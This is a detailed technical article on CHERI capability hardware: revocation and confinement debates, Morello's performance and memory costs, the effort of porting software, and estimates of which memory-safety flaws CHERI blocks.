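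Capabilities and ordinary addresses must not get mixed up. An attacker who corrupts a capability also clears its tag, and it would be dangerous for the processor to then treat the result as an ordinary address. Each CHERI instruction therefore works on one kind of pointer or the other, and the processor never uses the tag to choose between them. On MIPS, the team added a second set of load and store instructions for capabilities. Arm and RISC-V had too few unused bit patterns to encode a second set, so their versions have a mode in which most of the existing load and store instructions use capabilities.

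Hybrid code let the team build its software in stages. FreeBSD booted on the prototype in May 2012, two months before the team's compiler could generate CHERI code. By November the system could run individual pieces of code in sandboxes. An environment for running whole programs as pure-capability code followed in September 2015. At each stage, most of the software was ordinary FreeBSD code that other people had written and tested. CAL-TSS's developers, by contrast, had to write the software above their kernel themselves.

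The disadvantage of hybrid code is weaker protection. If `greet` were hybrid code with no marked pointers, the processor would check its writes only against the default data capability, which would normally also cover the return address. Pure-capability code avoids this weakness but has stricter requirements for the source code. For instance, some C programs store pointers in ordinary integers, which have room for the address but not for the bounds, permissions or tag.

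### From MIPS to Arm

The first CHERI processors were versions of a 64-bit MIPS design. The team ran them on FPGAs, chips with reconfigurable circuits, so it could revise the hardware and software together. In October 2011, a small purpose-built kernel ran a sandboxed program on one of these processors. The team chose a RISC design partly because it was easier to extend and reason about, and partly because phones, routers and similar devices used RISC processors and urgently needed better security.

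The CHERI researchers began working with Arm in 2014 to add capabilities to Arm's 64-bit instruction set. They had to work out which parts of CHERI were essential and which were only conveniences on MIPS. Tags, bounds and monotonicity were essential. The MIPS version also had separate registers for capabilities, as did the Magic Number Machine and the System 250, but these weren't essential, and Arm's version widened the ordinary registers instead. In 2017 the team sketched versions for RISC-V and for the x86 processors used in most PCs, and by 2019 it had worked out the RISC-V version in full. The 2023 specification drops MIPS.

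Arm announced Morello in September 2019, and *CHERI*, a set of slides by Watson, Moore and colleagues (2022), dates the first shipments to January 2022. Patents were a possible obstacle to wider use of CHERI. *DSbD CHERI and Morello Capability Essential IP* (Watson, Woodruff and colleagues, 2020) lists the ideas that any CHERI processor would need, from tagged memory to sealed capabilities, and states that neither Cambridge nor Arm has applied or will apply for patents on them. Other chip makers, including Arm's competitors, can therefore use those ideas without a licence from either.

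## Taking a capability back and stopping its spread

Revocation stops capabilities from working after they have been handed out. Confinement prevents a program from passing information or rights to parties it should not reach. Capabilities make both difficult because a holder can copy one without asking anyone, so the owner soon loses track of how many copies exist and who has them.

### Redell's indirection

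In the Berkeley doctoral thesis *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems*, Redell (1974) looked for a way to let people share capabilities freely and still take them back. Redell had in mind a "computer utility", a large shared machine on which members of the public would sell and rent programs and data to each other. An owner might need to take back access when an employee left the company or when someone renting a database fell behind on payments, even if the renter had sublet the database to people the owner had never met.

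Redell's solution was to put an extra link between the borrower and the object. Paul Karger, one of the people the CHERI team later credited, describes how it works in a Cambridge thesis, *Improving security and performance for capability systems* (1988). Suppose Ann owns a file and wants to lend it to Bob and Carol:

1. Ann creates two "revoker" capabilities, each of which points to the file.
2. She gives Bob a capability that points to the first revoker, and Carol one that points to the second.
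3. When Bob uses his capability, the system follows it to the revoker and from there to the file.
4. Bob lends the file to Dave in the same way, through a revoker of his own. Dave's capability now leads through Bob's revoker and then through Ann's.
5. Ann destroys the first revoker. Bob and Dave both lose access, even if Ann has never heard of Dave, while Carol can carry on.

Bob and Dave still have their capabilities, but these no longer give them access. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) therefore calls it a myth that capability systems cannot revoke access. Nobody can remove a capability from its holder, but an owner who has planned for revocation can make it useless.

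Having to plan for revocation in advance is a drawback, because if Ann gives Bob a direct capability by mistake, she cannot withdraw it later. Karger expected programmers who were not security specialists to make subtle errors of this kind. Following a long series of links also takes time. A processor can avoid most of this delay by caching where each series ends and clearing the cache whenever somebody revokes access, which happens rarely. Miller and colleagues report that two capability operating systems, KeyKOS and EROS, did this.

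Few of the early designers provided revocation. Of the machines in Levy's survey, only IBM's System/38 attempted it, through its user profiles. *Issues in Capability-Based Architectures* suggests that the other designers may have been unwilling to accept the overhead, but more likely were less worried about security. Herbert's CAP-3 did include Redell's revokers.

The designers of the original CAP doubted that revocation was needed. Wilkes and Needham thought of a capability as an unforgeable ticket that stays valid forever. CAP's filing system would not even let an owner destroy a file while somebody else had a saved capability for it. A central record of every capability would have allowed revocation, but they judged the overheads "prohibitive". As a compromise, they suggested a capability that a user could not save beyond the current session, so that the owner could refuse to issue another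 the next time that user logged in. This would work for Redell's late-paying renter, but not for an owner who needs to cut somebody off immediately.

Karger proposed a method that required no planning by the owner. Each object has a counter in a central table, and each capability stores the counter's value from when the capability was first used. To change who has access to an object, the system adds one to its counter and clears the processor's caches. The next time someone uses an old capability, its stored value doesn't match the counter, so the system checks again whether that user should have access. This check requires a separate record of who should have access, such as an access control list.

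### Sweeping memory on CHERI

All of these methods except the session limit need a lookup between the capability and the object, and CHERI has none. *Scaling CHERI Use After Free Protection to Millions of Allocations* (Nyman and Gülmez, 2026) presents this as a trade-off, because the system has to know where a capability is in memory before revoking it. In practice, the system searches for it, which Wilkes and Needham had feared tagged memory would require.

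CHERI systems use the search mainly for temporal memory safety, which means preventing a program from using an old pointer to access memory that has been freed and reused. Suppose a chat program requests 64 bytes for an incoming message and keeps two pointers to them. It frees the memory through one pointer but does not clear the other. The memory allocator then gives the same 64 bytes to another part of the program, which stores a user's permissions there. If the program later writes message text through the old pointer, the sender can change those permissions. Bounds checks do not stop this use-after-free bug, because the old pointer is still a valid capability with the correct bounds.

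CheriBSD, the CHERI version of FreeBSD, deals with it by delaying the reuse of memory. CheriBSD's *Heap temporal memory safety* outlines how the memory allocator and the kernel cooperate:

1. When the program frees the 64 bytes, the allocator puts them in quarantine and does not hand them out again yet.
2. The kernel sweeps through the program's memory looking for tagged capabilities. If it finds one that leads to quarantined memory, it clears the tag.
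3. The kernel and the allocator share a counter of completed sweeps, which tells the allocator how long to wait. A sweep that was already under way when the program freed the memory is not enough, because it may have passed the forgotten pointer earlier.
4. The allocator takes the 64 bytes out of quarantine and can use them for the permissions. The forgotten pointer no longer works.

Tags make this search reliable. On an ordinary processor, the number 119,700 in memory might be a pointer or a price, and a sweep that erased it could corrupt the program's data. On CHERI, the tag distinguishes a capability from ordinary data, and a program cannot disguise a usable capability as an ordinary number.

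The size of the quarantine determines how often the kernel has to sweep. If a program frees a gigabyte of memory every second and the kernel sweeps whenever the quarantine reaches a quarter of a gigabyte, it sweeps four times a second. Doubling the quarantine halves the number of sweeps but ties up another quarter of a gigabyte. The kernel can also save time by skipping pages that contain no capabilities.

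Sweeping is harder while the program is running. The program might copy an old capability from a page the kernel has not reached yet to one it has already cleaned, and the sweep would then miss it. The simplest precaution is to stop the program during the sweep. CHERIvoke, an early feasibility study, modelled the limits of what the hardware could do. Cornucopia, the full implementation that followed, stopped programs for too long to be practical, according to *Cornucopia Reloaded* (Filardo, Gutstein and colleagues, 2024), which describes its successor.

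The new version adds a "load barrier", an idea from garbage collection, to each page. When a program tries to load a capability from a page that the kernel has not yet swept, the processor interrupts the program so that the kernel can clean the page first. If the kernel also cleans the registers at the start, the program can never obtain an old capability to copy, and most of the sweep can happen while the program runs.

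The protection begins when the memory is reused, not when the program frees it, so until the sweep the forgotten pointer can still read and write the old chat message. That is much less dangerous than changing somebody's permissions, but the program keeps running with an undetected bug. *PoisonCap*, a paper from May 2026, points out that *Cornucopia Reloaded* therefore does not strictly prevent use after free, and proposes a special "poison" capability format to close this gap.

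Sweeping, though a practical way to revoke access to freed memory, is also less selective than Redell's method. It cancels every capability for a piece of memory, whoever holds it, whereas Redell's method let Ann cut off Bob without affecting Carol. To take a buffer back from a library and keep using the contents, a CHERI program would have to copy them elsewhere and free the original, unless it had placed some code between the library and the buffer from the start, as Redell's owners did with revokers.

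### Boebert's argument

Revocation limits how long a borrower can use a capability. Before the capability is revoked, confinement has to stop the borrower from passing it on or revealing what the borrower has learned. In 1984, Levy considered it "still an open issue" whether capabilities could form the basis of a secure system, since most capability systems did not restrict the passing of information.

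Military computers need such restrictions. Each program has a clearance level and each object has a classification. Under the usual rules, a program may read only objects at or below its own level and write only to objects at or above it. The ban on writing downward, called the *-property, defends against Trojan horses, which are programs that do something useful while secretly copying data to where a spy can read it.

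W. E. Boebert argued in 1984 that an "unmodified capability machine", in which capabilities alone control access, cannot enforce the *-property. Miller and colleagues set out the argument. There are two programs and two memory segments, one of each at a low level and one of each at a high level. A trusted part of the system gives out capabilities according to the rules. The low program may read and write the low segment, and the high program may read it but not write to it. Then:

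1. The low program takes its capability for writing to the low segment and stores it in that same segment.
2. The high program reads the low segment, as it is allowed to, and picks up the capability.
3. It reads a secret from the high segment and uses its new capability to write the secret into the low segment.
4. The low program reads the secret.

Neither program has forged anything, and the trusted part of the system never gave out a capability that broke the rules.

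Karger had published a similar criticism shortly before Boebert, and Karger's 1988 thesis still described capability systems as fundamentally unable to achieve confinement. In Karger's view, the difficulty was that holding a capability was enough to gain access, whereas an access control list at least gave the system a chance to check.

### Checking capabilities when they are used

Karger's answer was a modified machine named SCAP ("secure capability architecture"). When a program first uses a capability, the capability is not in the processor's cache, so the processor transfers control to a small trusted kernel. The kernel compares the program's level with the object's and loads the capability into the cache with only the rights that the rules allow. Later uses go through the cache without another check. In Boebert's example, the high program can still obtain the capability for writing to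 the low segment, but the kernel will not let it write.

The kernel can consult an access control list at the same time. Boebert's work led to a similar machine at Honeywell, the Secure Ada Target, which used a complex extra processor for the checks. Both designs stop the leak by giving up the principle that a capability is enough for access.

Earlier designers had tried to control what programs could pass on. Hydra could run a procedure without the right to store anything in objects that already existed outside it. Karger thought this too strict, because a text editor that saved backups in an existing file would stop working even when no secrets were involved. The PSOS design included "secure documents" that could not hold capabilities for writing.

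KeyKOS, the commercial system from Hardy's company, controlled which capabilities a program started with. A mechanism called a factory created new instances of a program and provided a way to check that each had only the capabilities it was supposed to have. If none of those capabilities led to anywhere a spy could read, a Trojan horse inside the program could not send data out.

Karger accepted that KeyKOS achieved confinement, but thought that doing so significantly reduced its performance. A factory also prevented a high-level program from reading low-level data directly, although the military rules permit this. The program had to go through a trusted filter, which required two domain crossings and two returns, whereas SCAP let it read the memory directly. Karger also estimated that a KeyKOS crossing might take about 3.5 times as many instructions as one on CAP, but called such comparisons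 "highly suspect" because the benchmarks were so different. Even if the estimate was right, it was an objection to the speed of KeyKOS, a working commercial system that already provided the confinement capability systems supposedly could not.

### Separating capabilities from data

Miller and colleagues found the flaw in Boebert's argument in its second step. The high program can pick up the capability only if permission to read data from a segment also lets it read capabilities. Most capability systems treat these as different operations. The trusted part of the system can therefore give out the following rights, which satisfy both military rules:

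| | Low segment | High segment |
|---|---|---|
| Low program | Read and write both data and capabilities | Write data |
| High program | Read data | Read and write both data and capabilities |

The low program can still store its capability in the low segment, but the high program can no longer load it as a capability. Data can travel upward, as the rules intend, but capabilities cannot cross between the levels. Miller and colleagues also cite a formal proof about EROS that Shapiro and Weber published in 2000. It showed that a capability system can achieve confinement and obey the *-property as long as it has separate controls for passing data and for passing capabilities.

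This answer is convincing for machines that have such controls. CAP had separate access rights for data and capabilities, and CHERI has separate permissions for loading and storing capabilities, so either could in principle grant the rights in the table. Someone must still set the permissions correctly, and they do not confine an ordinary CHERI program that shares memory with full permissions.

Boebert's argument still applies to systems that cannot distinguish capabilities from data. In Amoeba, for example, a capability was a hard-to-guess string of bits, and a program could send it anywhere it could send text. A system at Monash University in Australia also used passwords as capabilities but avoided the problem. The operating system gave each process a secret number, its lockword *L*. To write to an object with password *P*, the process had to present *P* ⊕ *L*, where ⊕ (exclusive or) compares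 two numbers bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. Combining the result with *L* again restores *P*.

To run a suspicious program, a process chose a number *V* and started the program with the lockword *L* ⊕ *V*. It then XORed *V* into each write password it shared with the program, which turned *P* ⊕ *L* into *P* ⊕ *L* ⊕ *V* and so matched the program's lockword. A write password that the program picked up from anywhere else would not match its lockword and would not work.

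In a mailing-list post, Frantz (2015) quotes Jerry Leichter's complaint that *Capability Myths Demolished* "cheats a bit" by answering each objection with an extension to the capability model. This seems unfair for confinement, since Dennis and Van Horn had already kept capabilities in separate lists in 1966, but it is fairer for revocation. Miller and colleagues put a small forwarding program between the borrower and the object, which works when programs communicate by sending messages. A program that reads memory directly sends no messages to forward, so revoking its access requires help from the system, such as Redell's revokers or CHERI's sweeps.

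### Who has access, and what they can infer

The replies to Boebert do not address a practical objection from Karger. After a leak, a security officer wants to know who could read the file. An access control list shows this immediately, but on a capability system somebody has to search every C-list. Karger thought this was why most commercial systems used access control lists. SCAP kept access control lists as well as capabilities, so the officer could look up who had access.

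Confinement also depends on how people use the system. In theory, a user can give a text editor a capability for one file and nothing else. But people expect to open other files while the editor is running, so on CAP the editor had access to the user's whole directory, and a Trojan horse in the editor could have reached any of the user's files. Karger blamed this on programmers and users who would not accept the necessary restrictions, rather than on capabilities themselves. The proposed remedy was a trusted program that would look up file names for the editor and ask the user about any unexpected request.

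Even a system that confines every capability can leak information through its storage accounting. Suppose a low-level program deletes a file while a high-level program still has a capability for it. If the system keeps the file until the last capability disappears, the file still counts against the low-level user's quota, which reveals that somebody at a higher level is using it. A Trojan horse could send a message by keeping its capabilities for some files and giving up others. Karger concluded that a system with both secrecy levels and storage quotas has to delete files at once, so a capability cannot stay valid for ever.

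## What Morello costs in speed, memory and rewritten code

Before Morello, CHERI programs ran in software emulators or on FPGAs at about 100 megahertz, which was too slow for a desktop or a busy server. Morello runs at 2.5 gigahertz. Arm built it so that researchers and companies could try capabilities on large amounts of real software, and never intended to sell it.

### The chip and who received it

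Arm announced Morello in 2019 and first shipped it in January 2022. Its designers started from the Neoverse N1, a fast processor already on the market. *The Arm Morello Evaluation Platform*, by Grisenthwaite, Barnes and colleagues, describes a 7-nanometre chip with four modified N1 processors and a graphics processor. The designers widened every general-purpose register from 64 to 129 bits, enough to hold a capability and its tag. The chip still runs existing 64-bit Arm programs unchanged.

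Arm included some features in Morello purely for comparison, such as two ways of storing tags. The first sets aside a little under 1% of memory for tags and fetches them separately, with a cache to avoid most of the extra reads. The second puts them in the bits that normally hold error-correcting codes, as IBM's current servers seem to do, but this leaves Morello without error correction. Researchers can run the same program both ways to measure how much time the separate reads take.

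UKRI, the UK's research funding agency, supported Morello through Digital Security by Design, a five-year programme that began in 2019 (*Biting the CHERI bullet*, 2025). *Assessing the Viability of an Open-Source CHERI Desktop Software Ecosystem*, a 2021 post on the Cambridge blog Light Blue Touchpaper, puts the whole programme, including Morello, at £187 million. The programme also paid universities and small companies to experiment with the boards, while larger companies such as Microsoft and Google did their own research. Arm had delivered about 450 boards to around 50 institutions when Grisenthwaite and colleagues wrote.

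### A processor designed in twelve months

The programme's timetable left a year to design the processor, so the designers kept as much of the N1 as they could, including parts that didn't suit capabilities. *Early performance results from the prototype Morello microarchitecture* (Watson, Clarke and colleagues, 2023) traces much of Morello's slowness to three of these parts.

One cause of Morello's slowdown is branch prediction. A fast processor predicts where a jump leads, starts on the instructions there, and discards the work if the prediction was wrong. On Morello, the program counter is a capability with its own bounds, and a call from one library to another changes those bounds. Morello's predictor, which comes from the N1 core, predicts only addresses, so the processor sometimes has to stop until it has the new bounds. Short functions slow down most, because they contain little other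 work to fill the wait.

The way Morello stores capabilities also slows it down. The operating system can forbid programs to store capabilities in a particular page, and revocation sweeps rely on this feature. Whether a store is allowed therefore depends on the value's tag. The N1 had no efficient way to handle a fault that depends on the data, so Morello delays the store until the data is ready. Newer Arm processors already handle a similar problem for the Memory Tagging Extension (MTE), a simpler form of memory protection, so they should not need this delay.

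Arm did not widen Morello's paths to memory, so storing two capabilities takes two cycles and two places in the queue of pending writes, whereas storing two ordinary pointers takes one of each. Arm also kept the queue at the length it had chosen for ordinary code.

*Picking a CHERI Allocator*, a 2023 study of memory allocators on Morello, reported far larger performance gaps between capability code and ordinary code than expected.

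### From a 30% slowdown to an estimated 3%

To find out how much of the slowdown was temporary, Watson and colleagues needed to change the processor and measure it again, so they used an FPGA version of Morello built from the same design files as the chip. It ran at only about 10 megahertz, and a full set of tests took around a week, even with reduced inputs.

The tests were seven programs from SPECint 2006, an industry-standard benchmark suite, including a file compressor, a video encoder and a Go player. The team compiled each one as pure-capability code and compared it with a conventional version on the same processor design. Heap temporal safety was off, so the results leave out the overhead of revocation. These are the average slowdowns:

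| Code | Processor | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Pure-capability | Morello as shipped | 30.5% |
| Pure-capability, with the Benchmark ABI | Morello as shipped | 15.2% |
| Pure-capability, with the Benchmark ABI | Store delay removed | 7.7% |
| Pure-capability, with the Benchmark ABI | Store delay removed, longer write queue | 6.3% |
| Conventional, with pointers padded to 128 bits | Store delay removed, longer write queue | 2.2% to 3.2% |

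The Benchmark ABI is a way of compiling programs that avoids the branch-prediction problem by giving the program counter the same very wide bounds throughout, so jumps never change them. Data pointers keep their narrow bounds, but the program loses some protection against an attacker who redirects its jumps. The Benchmark ABI is therefore only for measurement, to estimate how fast fully protected code would run on a future processor that could predict bounds.

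The last row differs because its programs use no capabilities for their pointers. The compiler makes each pointer 16 bytes long but uses only the eight that hold the address. Watson and colleagues believe that longer pointers are CHERI's main unavoidable overhead, so they treat this result as an estimate for a well-optimised CHERI processor. The range comes from two ways of accessing global variables, one of which requires an extra lookup.

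The fall from 30.5% to 6.3% is solid evidence that the shipped chip exaggerates CHERI's overhead, because the team measured capability code at every step. The further fall to about 3% depends on the assumption about pointer length. Padded code never narrows a pointer's bounds, for example, so the 3% figure omits any unavoidable overhead from doing that. The padding also left some pointers at their old size, such as those saved from registers. The team attributes part of the remaining gap to immature compilers and to the lack of an instruction that would speed up array access. This is plausible, but no capability code in the tests had an overhead as low as 3%.

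The average overhead might also have been higher if the tests had included the suite's C compiler, Perl interpreter and vehicle-scheduling program, because programs like these tend to use many pointers. The compiler and interpreter were too old to have CHERI versions, and the team left out the scheduling program partly because longer pointers added padding to its data. However, the team reports lower overheads on the real chip with full-sized inputs.

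Capabilities added less than 6% to the area of the processors and their caches in Morello as shipped, but the improvements would take up more space. Grisenthwaite and colleagues say that a predictor with room for full capabilities has a "non-trivial area cost", although a smaller one could predict that the bounds stay the same. No version of Morello has combined the 6% area with the 3% slowdown, and the overhead of a second-generation processor remains unknown. If its designers solve the branch-prediction problem, an overhead of 2% to 6% seems reasonable to expect for programs like these seven.

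### Why longer pointers slow some programs more than others

A processor keeps recently used data in caches, which are much faster than main memory but much smaller. Longer pointers fill them sooner.

In a linked list of 8-byte numbers, each item holds a number and a pointer to the next item. With ordinary 8-byte pointers, an item takes 16 bytes. With capabilities, the pointer alone takes 16 bytes and has to start at an address divisible by 16, so the compiler adds eight bytes of padding after the number and the item takes 32 bytes.

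Morello's fastest data cache holds 64 kilobytes, enough for 4,096 linked-list items with ordinary pointers (16 bytes each) or 2,048 with capabilities (32 bytes each). If a program repeatedly goes through a linked list of 3,000 numbers, the list fits in this cache with ordinary pointers, but with capabilities the processor has to keep fetching items from a slower cache. If the program stored the same numbers in an array, which needs no pointers between items, capabilities would make almost no difference.

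The effect also depends on the amount of data. A list too large to fit in any cache is slow with either kind of pointer, so the relative difference can shrink.

### Six databases on Morello

Databases are a harder test than SPECint because they organise data in many ways, some with far more pointers than others. In *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?*, Meignan--Masson, Fink and colleagues (2026) tried to convert six databases to pure-capability code. They compared each converted database with its ordinary version on the same Morello board, using standard workloads and data sets of several sizes.

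| Database | Type | Slowdown with CHERI |
|---|---|---|
| Redis | Key-value store in memory | 5% |
| LevelDB | Key-value store that saves to disk | 53% in memory, 48% with disk |
| SQLite | Transactions, embedded in other programs | Within measurement error |
| LadyBugDB | Graphs | Negligible |
| DuckDB | Data analysis | Only simple queries worked |
| MySQL | Transactions, as a server | Not converted |

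The paper's summary gives CHERI's overhead as 20% to 60%, but of the four databases that ran fully, only LevelDB falls in that range. The other three slowed down by 5% or less. The summary is therefore a better guide to the risk for a pointer-heavy database than to how much a typical one would slow down.

LevelDB first stores new records in a skip list, a linked list with extra pointers that let searches skip ahead. When Meignan--Masson and colleagues tested a skip list by itself, capabilities slowed it by 15% to 56%, depending on the operation. A B+ tree, which packs many records into each large node and so follows fewer pointers, slowed by 13% to 33%. The worst case was a queue shared by two threads that repeatedly updated its pointers, which took more than nine times as long. With more threads, the slowdown fell to 149%, when the threads spent more of their time waiting for each other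 anyway.

Memory use followed the same pattern. Redis and LevelDB, which rely heavily on pointers, needed up to 66% more memory. SQLite and LadyBugDB, which mostly use integers to link their records, needed very little extra. Redis used much more memory without losing much speed, probably because it spent most of its time on other work.

Morello's design faults also contribute to these slowdowns. The team ran standard pure-capability code on the shipped chip, so the programs could suffer from all three problems that the Cambridge and Arm researchers identified. The team's timings of single instructions are consistent with this. Morello loaded capabilities as quickly as ordinary integers but stored pairs of them at half the speed, and LevelDB slowed down most on workloads with many insertions. A better processor would probably reduce the 53% slowdown considerably, but any processor with 128-bit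 capabilities will still need the extra memory.

For comparison, Arm's Memory Tagging Extension (MTE) slowed databases by about 5% to 10% on a commercial server, but it offers weaker protection than Morello. It leaves pointers at 64 bits and requires few changes outside the memory allocator.

### How much code has to change

Before the Morello boards arrived, CHERI's developers had mainly converted systems software, such as FreeBSD's own programs and the PostgreSQL database. *Assessing the Viability of an Open-Source CHERI Desktop Software Ecosystem* (Watson, Laurie and Richardson, 2021) describes a three-month project to convert a desktop for Unix-like systems, from the code that draws windows up to applications such as a document viewer. The conversion required changes to roughly 1,600 of about six million lines of code, or 0.026%.

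In 2026, Liu, Yamazaki and Ugawa described a harder case, the standard interpreter for the programming language Ruby. They changed 464 of about 600,000 lines, or 0.077%. That is three times the desktop's rate but still very little. The rate varied much more between individual parts of the desktop:

| Software | Lines of code | Lines changed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| KIO, a file-access library | 115,000 | 1 | 0.0009% |
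| X server, which manages the display | 200,000 | 6 | 0.003% |
| LibXt, an older interface library | 34,000 | 47 | 0.138% |
| Fontconfig, which finds fonts | 28,000 | 118 | 0.424% |
| Whole desktop | 6,000,000 | about 1,600 | 0.026% |
| Ruby interpreter | 600,000 | 464 | 0.077% |

Line counts are a poor measure of how hard it was to find the lines that needed changing. The compiler flagged many of the problems, and Watson and colleagues got the basic window libraries working in about eight hours. But some faults appeared only as crashes, often long after the mistakes that caused them. The part of the desktop that runs its own small programming language took about a week to convert, even though the team had already converted a similar system. The team included leading CHERI developers, so other programmers would probably have needed longer.

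Neither study shows that the converted software was finished. The desktop team did only limited testing, in an emulator, and one of the window manager's colour themes still crashed on a bounds violation. The Ruby interpreter, also tested in an emulator, passed 29,609 of 34,046 tests. Most failures had mundane causes, such as a missing library, but 688 remained unexplained. Liu and colleagues left out Ruby's just-in-time compiler, which generates machine code while a program runs and would need a new version for CHERI.

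### C habits that break

Most of the changes are to code that treats a pointer as just a number. The C standard often doesn't guarantee that such code will work, but it works on ordinary processors, so programmers came to rely on it.

A common example involves `realloc`, the function that enlarges a block of memory and may move it. Suppose a 100-byte block starts at address 1000, and a pointer named `cursor` points to address 1040 inside it. The program asks for 200 bytes, and the block moves to address 5000. Many programs update `cursor` by adding the distance the block has moved:

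```c
cursor = cursor + (new_block - old_block);
```

On an ordinary processor, `cursor` now points to 5040, as intended. On CHERI, it has the address 5040 but still has the bounds of the old block, so the program stops when it next uses the pointer. The solution is to derive the pointer from the new block, using an offset that the program saved before the move:

```c
cursor = new_block + offset;
```

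Watson and colleagues found this mistake in several desktop libraries and added a check to the compiler's debugging tools to catch it earlier.

Ruby's garbage collector records which objects are in use by setting single bits in an array of `uintptr_t`, an integer type large enough to hold a pointer. On an ordinary 64-bit machine, each element has 64 bits, so the bit for object 100 is bit 36 of the second element. On CHERI, each element takes up 128 bits, so the program tries to set bit 100 of the first element. But only 64 of those bits can hold an integer, and the rest are for the capability's bounds and permissions. As a result, the program sets the wrong bit or none at all. Using a type that always has exactly 64 bits fixes this.

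Other habits fail for similar reasons:

| Habit | Problem on CHERI | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| Storing a pointer in a `long` | The integer keeps only the address | Use `uintptr_t` |
| Scanning the stack from the address of a local variable | The capability covers only that variable | Start from the stack pointer |
| Treating any number that looks like a pointer as one | An ordinary number has no tag | Check the tag first |
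| Doing arithmetic on a return address to identify a function | The capability is sealed | Convert it to a plain integer first |
| Keeping the old pointer when a block grows without moving | The old bounds exclude the new space | Use the pointer that the allocator returns |

Checking the tag can even improve a program, because the tag distinguishes pointers from ordinary numbers, as it does in a revocation sweep. In one set of tests without tag checks, Ruby's garbage collector treated 350 integers as pointers, each of which could have kept an unused object in memory.

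Many of the fixes also make the code better C for any processor. By the time the desktop team published its report, open-source projects had accepted nearly all the general fixes it had submitted. The Ruby changes themselves had little effect on speed. On an ordinary Intel processor, Liu and colleagues found that the modified interpreter averaged 98.2% of the original's speed.

Software closer to the hardware takes far more work to convert. Shaw (2025), in *CHERI Linux*, reports that a pure-capability version of the Linux kernel changed 4,133 files and added 115,253 lines, although some of those lines may support new hardware rather than adapt existing code. A converted program also needs converted libraries. Meignan--Masson and colleagues could not convert MySQL because they found no pure-capability version of the cryptography library it uses.

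A small number of changes can also mean that programmers settled for less protection. In the converted Ruby interpreter, a pointer to an object can reach the rest of its heap block, so the hardware will not stop an overflow from one Ruby object into the next. The converted SQLite leaves its memory allocator's private records within reach of ordinary pointers, because restricting those pointers would have required more changes to the allocator. Both programs count as pure-capability code, but CHERI could enforce tighter bounds on their pointers.

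## Which attacks CHERI stops and which it leaves open

Many current defences against memory errors depend on secrets or chance. Address randomisation, for instance, loads a program at unpredictable addresses, and it stops helping once an attacker learns them. In a 2024 paper, CHERI's designers, Watson and colleagues, describe the stronger aim of closing certain classes of error deterministically, so that the same illegal access fails every time, even if the attacker knows the memory layout.

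CHERI is designed to stop attacks that use forged or corrupted pointers, access memory outside an object's bounds, or use an old pointer to reach memory that now holds something else. This protection does not extend to programs that do the wrong thing with valid pointers. For example, KMail, an email program, once had a bug that turned off encryption when a user delayed sending a message. A bug like that needs no illegal memory access, so running KMail on a CHERI processor would not have prevented it.

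### Where the 70% figure comes from

Advocates of CHERI often say that memory errors cause 70% of security flaws. Moore traces the number to a 2019 conference talk by Matt Miller of Microsoft, who reported that memory-safety flaws made up about 70% of Microsoft's CVEs (entries in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities) each year from 2006 to 2018.

The figure therefore describes one company with a lot of C and C++ code, and it measures the share of flaws rather than the damage they cause. Schreyer (2026) reports in *CHERI under Fault Injection* that the share on Android fell from 76% to 24% in six years as developers adopted memory-safe languages. UKRI (2025) nevertheless calls 70% typical of everything from embedded devices to servers.

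### Judging old bugs on paper

Researchers have mostly estimated CHERI's benefit by going through known flaws and deciding whether it would have stopped each one. Their estimates depend heavily on what they count as stopping a flaw.

Microsoft's security staff examined every memory-safety flaw reported to the company in 2019 to see whether CHERI would have stopped it. Their paper, *Security Analysis of CHERI ISA* (Joly, ElSherei and Amar, 2020), concluded that CHERI, "combined with other mitigations", would have deterministically stopped at least two thirds of them. *Mon CHÉRI* (Gülmez, Englund and colleagues, 2024) breaks the result down. CHERI's default protection would have stopped 31% of the flaws, and revocation of freed heap memory another 24%. At least 12% more involved memory that a program read before writing to it.

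These shares add up to 67%, which is presumably where the two-thirds figure comes from. But CHERI does not prevent reads of uninitialised memory. Compilers and memory allocators can prevent them by clearing memory first, and Watson and colleagues confirm that Microsoft's analysis assumed they would. CHERI's own contribution was therefore about 55%, and only 31% without revocation. If memory errors made up 70% of all Microsoft's flaws that year, two thirds of them would be a little under half of all flaws.

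The desktop study by Watson, Laurie and Richardson looked at published flaws in the software they had converted. They counted a flaw as mitigated if the software's developers would no longer have considered it a vulnerability. Few projects publish their criteria, so the team inferred them from past security notices. A flaw counted as mitigated if an attack that would have run the attacker's code only caused a crash, but not if the flaw just became harder to exploit. The team assumed that revocation was on, relied mainly on the developers' own descriptions, and judged compartments that existed only as whiteboard sketches.

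| Software | Reviewed | Memory protection helps | Compartments help | Either helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X.org, which manages windows | 11 notices | 91% | Not counted | 91% |
| Qt, an interface toolkit | 11 notices | 36% | 55% | 82% |
| KDE, a desktop and its applications | 28 notices | 14% | 43% | 43% |
| Five libraries for fonts, images and XML | 22 flaws | 36% | 100% | 100% |

The study's summary gives only the last column, which makes memory protection look more effective than the team found it to be. In KDE, most flaws were design errors, such as running commands hidden in a file. In the five libraries, memory protection dealt with all eight flaws that could have let an attacker run code, but most of the others only caused crashes, and a compartment would be needed to stop a bad image from crashing the whole application. The 82% for Qt is uncertain because it represents nine notices,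 and for five of them the team wrote only that compartments might help or would help partially.

*Understanding the Security Impact of CHERI on the Operating System Kernel* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sorts 439 flaws in the Linux and FreeBSD kernels by the harm each one led to. At least two people examined each flaw, and the researchers were not involved in developing CHERI.

| Result of the flaw | Flaws | Does CHERI block it? |
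|---|---|---|
| Access outside an object's bounds | 94 | Yes |
| Use of an invalid pointer, most often a null one | 60 | Yes |
| Use after free | 113 | Only with revocation |
| Broken access control or other wrong behaviour | 64 | No |
| Resource leak, or a processor that never becomes free | 48 | No |
| Read of uninitialised memory | 31 | No |
| Double free, deliberate halt and others | 29 | No |

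That comes to 61% with revocation and 35% without it. The lower figure applies today, because CheriBSD's kernel does not revoke its own capabilities. A kernel allocates and frees memory so often that Li and colleagues are unsure whether there is a practical way to revoke them.

Even these figures may be too high, depending on which flaws count as blocked. A null pointer contains address 0, where there is usually no memory, so an ordinary kernel normally crashes when it uses one, and a CHERI kernel still crashes. Li and colleagues count such flaws as blocked, whereas the desktop team did not credit memory protection with fixing them. Leaving out all 60 invalid-pointer flaws would reduce the totals to 47% and 21%, but that would exclude too many, since some invalid pointers do lead to sensitive data.

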